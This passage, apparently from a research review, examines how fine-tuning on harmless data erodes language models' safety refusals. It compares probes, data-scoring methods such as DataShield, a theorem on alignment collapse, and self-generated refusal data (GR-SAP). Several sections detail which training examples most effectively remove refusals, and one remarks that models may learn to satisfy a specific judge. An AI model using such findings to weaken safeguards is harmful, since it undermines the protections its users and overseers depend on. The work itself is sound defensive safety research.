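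Fine-tuning on mathematics data can make a model unsafe. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of Llama-3-8B on 5,000 GSM8K problems, and a moderation model then flagged 67% of its answers to harmful prompts. They trained for three epochs with one example per step, which makes 15,000 updates instead of 200. The prompts and the judge were also different, but the amount of training probably explains much of the gap.

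### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but act on the difference less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes to each aligned model's internal activity and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of the harmful requests.

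The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the answer, where the probe's scores for harmful requests moved towards those for harmless ones. In the models that refused less, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there at its original threshold, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Models that lost more separation between the two sets of scores at this position tended to show larger rises in compliance, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between the separation retained and the rise in compliance.

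This fits Qi and colleagues' evidence that the first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether a model refuses. It doesn't prove that the change causes the compliance, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources, where the models that refused less kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request.

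A provider can use this result without reweighting the fine-tuning data. A monitor that reads the model's activity at the end of the request, calibrated on the aligned model, should keep working after harmless fine-tuning, at least on requests like those in its calibration set. It may miss many others, since the probe at this position flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from other sources even before fine-tuning.

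### Which harmless examples do the damage?

In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for the damaging examples in Alpaca. They ranked its examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of 100 harmful examples, according to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 closest matches, most of which had a list format, was enough to weaken its refusals.

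Hsiung and colleagues got a stronger effect without using harmful examples to select the training data. They grouped Alpaca's examples into 20 clusters by representation and fine-tuned on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions. The model's harmfulness score rose from 0% to 56%. Fine-tuning on the closest matches to harmful data gave 41%, and fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 75%. They suggest that the model overfits when the training examples are all alike. If so, very uneven weights could carry a similar risk, because they concentrate training on a few examples.

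*DataShield* scores each example before fine-tuning by how much it should push the model towards compliance. It starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal. It averages the model's internal activity over the compliant answers and over the refusals, and takes the difference between the averages as a "compliance direction". An example's score is the distance along this direction from the activity at the end of the request to the average activity over the target answer. The end of the request stands in for the answer the model would have given on its own, which would take more compute to generate.

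To test the scores, they fine-tuned models on either the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered harmfully. The share was 9.5% before fine-tuning.

| 1,000 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 32.0% | 85.0% |
| Random | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Lowest scores | 0.0% | 1.5% |

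These gaps are much larger than the spread between seeds, at least for Dolly. Ordinary moderation couldn't have produced them. When the researchers instead chose the 1,000 Dolly examples that the guardrail Llama Guard 3 8B rated safest, the model gave harmful answers to 48% of the requests, far more than after random selection.

The high-scoring examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, which is a problem for a customer who wants a model that answers such questions at length. The difference in length may also make the low-scoring examples look safer than they are, since a model that has learned to answer briefly gives a judge less to flag.

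*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) partly explains how harmless data can weaken a model's safety. If an aligned model tends to refuse a harmless request, training it to answer that request also trains it against refusing, and the change can carry over to harmful requests. A filter that looks for harmful content would not flag such an example. Matching the data to a safe reference might not remove it either, because a good reference should itself contain helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous. Without them, the model may refuse too many harmless requests.

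### Does similarity to safety data help or hurt?

In their main experiment, Hsiung and colleagues found that a model's refusals survive fine-tuning less well when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used to align it. This seems to contradict the idea of pulling fine-tuning data towards a safe reference.

To control the alignment data, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose either the safety examples whose representations were most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, or a random sample. After the later fine-tuning, models aligned on the most similar examples gave harmful answers up to 10 percentage points more often than models aligned on the least similar. Their explanation is that a model that learned to refuse from a narrow range of examples easily stops refusing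 when it is trained on similar examples again.

This experiment varies the alignment data and keeps the customer's data fixed, whereas reweighting does the opposite. Its harmless datasets also resemble the safety data in subject or form but don't contain refusals. So the result doesn't imply that training on refusals like the original ones is harmful, and the GR-SAP experiments described below suggest that such training helps.

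Whether there is a real conflict depends on what the customer's file contains. In case B, weighting on requests and answers together moves weight to refusals, and similarity to the safety data is what the provider wants. Case C has no refusals, so if the provider estimates the weights from word counts or vectors, the harmless examples that most resemble the reference will get the largest weights. One of them might be a student's question about which cleaning products react with each other, paired with a helpful answer. An aligned model may be somewhat inclined to refuse such questions, so these examples could do the most damage.

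None of these studies tests that prediction directly. The closest evidence is the SOT experiment in which using a general safe reference led to more harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning, although its data also contained planted harmful examples. A provider in case C should probably add some refusals to the file before reweighting toward a reference made of refusals.

### Is some damage unavoidable?

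Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that harmless fine-tuning can damage safety even when its first steps barely affect it. They measure the damage as the rise in average log-loss on safety examples. They also assume that the aligned model starts with the lowest possible loss there, which makes the damage equal to the safety alignment gap. If Δ is the change in the parameters, the damage near the starting point is approximately

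½ · Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix for the safety data. It measures how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's answers.

The main theorem requires what the researchers call the Alignment Instability Condition. Nearly all of F must be concentrated in a few sensitive directions. The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss must start out almost perpendicular to them, with a component of at most ε. Finally, the gradient must turn towards those directions as training proceeds, at a rate of at least γ:

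‖F^(1/2) · P · ∇g · g‖ ≥ γ,

where P keeps only the sensitive directions and ∇g describes the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. After training for a time t, the model has then moved in the sensitive directions by

‖F^(1/2) · P · Δ‖ ≥ ½γt² − εt − (a remainder of order t³),

for all t up to some unspecified limit. The damage is about half the square of this distance, so the researchers conclude that it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

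The theorem has several gaps as a quantitative result. Its lower limit on the damage is negative, and so implies no damage, until t exceeds 2ε/γ. For plain gradient descent, t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With 200 steps at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, t is 0.004, so γ would have to be more than 500 times ε for the limit to be positive. The approximation for the damage, as stated, also has an error of order t³, because the parameters as a whole move a distance proportional to t. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the t⁴ law needs a further argument that this error is negligible.

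Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which they consider too computationally demanding. A few eigenvalues dominate their estimate of F, but they calculated that estimate from only 100 safety examples. If each example supplied one gradient, the estimate could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, whatever the true matrix looks like. They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. This score mostly separated damaging datasets from benign ones when they trained all the parameters, but not clearly when they trained LoRA adapters, which many providers use.

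The experiments of Cao and colleagues don't fit a slow start well. In the adapter runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 of the 200 steps, compared with 22 points at the end. Under a t⁴ law, less than 1% of the damage would have occurred by then, even allowing for the falling learning rate. This isn't a refutation, because compliance and log-loss are different quantities and the theorem gives only a minimum. But the early rise suggests that the fine-tuning gradient often affects refusals from the beginning.

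The researchers call the damage "structurally inevitable", but it is inevitable only where their condition holds. Most of the GSM8K and MedQA runs left refusals almost intact. The theorem is still a reason to be careful with scores like DataShield's, which the provider calculates once, on the aligned model. An example that does no damage at the first step may do some later.

### Adding refusals that the model wrote

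The direct remedy in case C is to add refusals from outside the fine-tuning data. Bianchi and colleagues showed that a few hundred demonstrations can make a large difference, and later studies use their method as a baseline called SafeInstr. The probe results suggest why so few might be enough. If the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, the added examples only have to reconnect that distinction to refusal.

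The ideal examples would be those that the developer used to align the model, but developers rarely publish them. In *GR-SAP*, Fang and colleagues get the model to generate a substitute:

1. They tell the model that it refused a request in one of 38 areas of harm, such as theft or cybercrime, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the opening words of its reply, so that the model continues with a request. This gives 512 candidates per area, or 19,456 in all.
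2. They remove candidates that are unusually predictable or unpredictable text, near-duplicates, and requests that have drifted from the area.
3. The model answers the remaining requests. A guardrail, WildGuard, flags the unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10%.
4. For each flagged answer, they tell the model that the request is harmful and ask it to refuse, then use the new answer instead.

The process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 processor. During fine-tuning, the generated examples make up 10% of the data, and half of them come from the rewritten cases if there are enough.

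The paper's theory begins with an identity:

KL(original data ‖ generated data) = KL(original requests ‖ generated requests) + average KL(original answers ‖ the model's answers).

Fang and colleagues then use the generated data as the proxy in the theorem of Chen and colleagues. They argue that both divergences are small, so the model should keep most of its safety. For the requests, their evidence is MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1. They calculated it for OLMo2, whose developer did publish the alignment data. The generated requests scored 0.455, while three public safety datasets scored between 0.25 and 0.32. The generated requests are clearly the better match, but a score of 0.455 doesn't show that the KL divergence is small. The divergence is infinite if the filters exclude anything that the original data contain.

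A simpler argument supports training on the model's own answers. The average log-loss on them is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives every answer the same probability as the aligned model did, and any excess over that minimum is the KL divergence between the two models. The added examples therefore penalise drift from the aligned model on the generated requests. By Pinsker's inequality, a small enough excess would also limit how much the refusal rate changes on requests of that kind.

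### How well generated refusals work

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, repeating each run three times. The table shows what percentage of the models' answers to harmful prompts WildGuard flagged, averaged over the tasks and four sets of prompts.

| Training data | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6 | 3.7 | 12.4 | 37.3 |
| Task only | 1.0 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 45.5 |
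| Task and BeaverTails | 14.0 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| Task and AEGIS | 2.5 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Task and GR-SAP | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 13.7 |

All four models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning. For OLMo2, the original alignment data gave 0.6%, about the same as the generated data. The two public datasets, BeaverTails and AEGIS, were less reliable. Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe than training on the task alone, so adding safety data is a poor idea unless the provider has checked the answers. Performance on the customer's task usually fell by less than one percentage point, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 82% to 73% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution.

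The theory explains only a small part of this improvement. It assumes that the added answers come from the aligned model itself. Llama 3's rate was 5.9% with such answers and no filtering or rewriting, hardly better than the 6.3% without any safety data. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, while replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%. Nearly all of the benefit for Llama 3 therefore came from teaching the model to refuse requests it used to answer. WildGuard both chose which answers to rewrite and judged the final models, so the models may have learned to satisfy this judge in particular.

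When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on GSM8K, raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% increased its rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts from 0.9% to 8.1%. The bound suggests the opposite effect, because the larger share increases λ from 0.11 to 0.43 and cuts the penalty term by almost three quarters. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmful answers to noise in the added data. Another possibility is that the rewritten cases ran out, so the larger safety set contained a higher proportion of the examples that had helped so little.

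These results are less informative about case C than they could be, because ordinary fine-tuning on the five tasks, all mathematics or short-answer questions, did little damage to OLMo2 and only moderate damage to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Alpaca or Dolly would be a harder test, since fine-tuning on them did far more damage in the experiments of Cao and colleagues.

### When the file isn't harmless after all

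A provider can't always be sure it is dealing with case C. Peng and colleagues tested SafeInstr on Llama-2-7B, using data from a sentiment task (SST-2) with a growing share of harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With added safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 27% |
| 10% | 79% | 48% |
| 20% | 75% | 60% |
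| 50% | 82% | 62% |

The added examples lower the rate by 46 points when the harmful share is 5%, but by only 15 to 20 points when it is 20% or more. The idealised model of case A predicts a weakening effect like this. If refusals are 3% of the data and harmful answers to similar requests are 5%, a model that reproduces the data refuses such requests about 38% of the time. If harmful answers are 50%, it refuses about 6% of the time.

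In Peng and colleagues' tests on harmless data, SafeInstr lowered Llama-2-7B's average rate of harmful answers from 52% to 19%, but it also lowered average task accuracy from 85% to 65%. They were comparing SafeInstr with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully. Reducing the weight of harmful examples to nearly zero would stop them from competing with the refusals, so filtering out harmful examples and adding refusals work better together than either does alone.

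### When lower weights on harmless examples can still help

Exact density ratios do nothing in case C, but a provider can still lower the weights of harmless examples for another reason, such as a high DataShield score. *DataShield* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 Alpaca examples, with and without the highest-scoring fifth. Removing that fifth reduced harmful answers from 61.8% to 32.5% on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, and from 47.5% to 14.5% on HarmBench. Removing a fifth chosen by a different score, GradSafe, left the DirectHarm4 rate at 58.3%, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the improvement. Even with DataShield filtering, the fine-tuned model was less safe than the original, whose rates were 11.0% on DirectHarm4 and 9.5% on HarmBench. When the fine-tuning data came from Dolly instead of Alpaca, filtering reduced the HarmBench rate from 80.0% to 37.5%.

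Filtering of this kind can help if a minority of the examples causes most of the damage, the score identifies them, and the customer can do without them. The score has to reflect the examples' effect on the model, and not every score does. In SEAL's test on harmless data, its selection did no better than random selection.

Lower weights can also help by reducing the total amount of training. In the DataShield experiments, Llama's rate on HarmBench was 13% after training on 1,000 random examples from Dolly and 80% after 10,000. Under plain gradient descent, giving every example a weight of 0.5 halves each step, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. AdamW, the optimiser that Cao and colleagues used, rescales the gradients and cancels almost all of this effect. The provider would do better to lower the learning rate or stop earlier, though the model would then learn the customer's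 task somewhat less well.

Once the provider adds refusals, it can use density ratios again. Suppose it adds 556 refusals to the 5,000 examples of case C, so that refusals make up 10% of the data, as in GR-SAP. If half of the reference distribution is refusals, each refusal needs a weight of 5 and every other example a weight of 0.556. The effective sample size is about 2,000, ten times as large as in case B. It is uncertain whether this stronger emphasis on refusals would help, because Llama 3 became less safe in the GR-SAP experiments when safety data made up 30% of the mixture.
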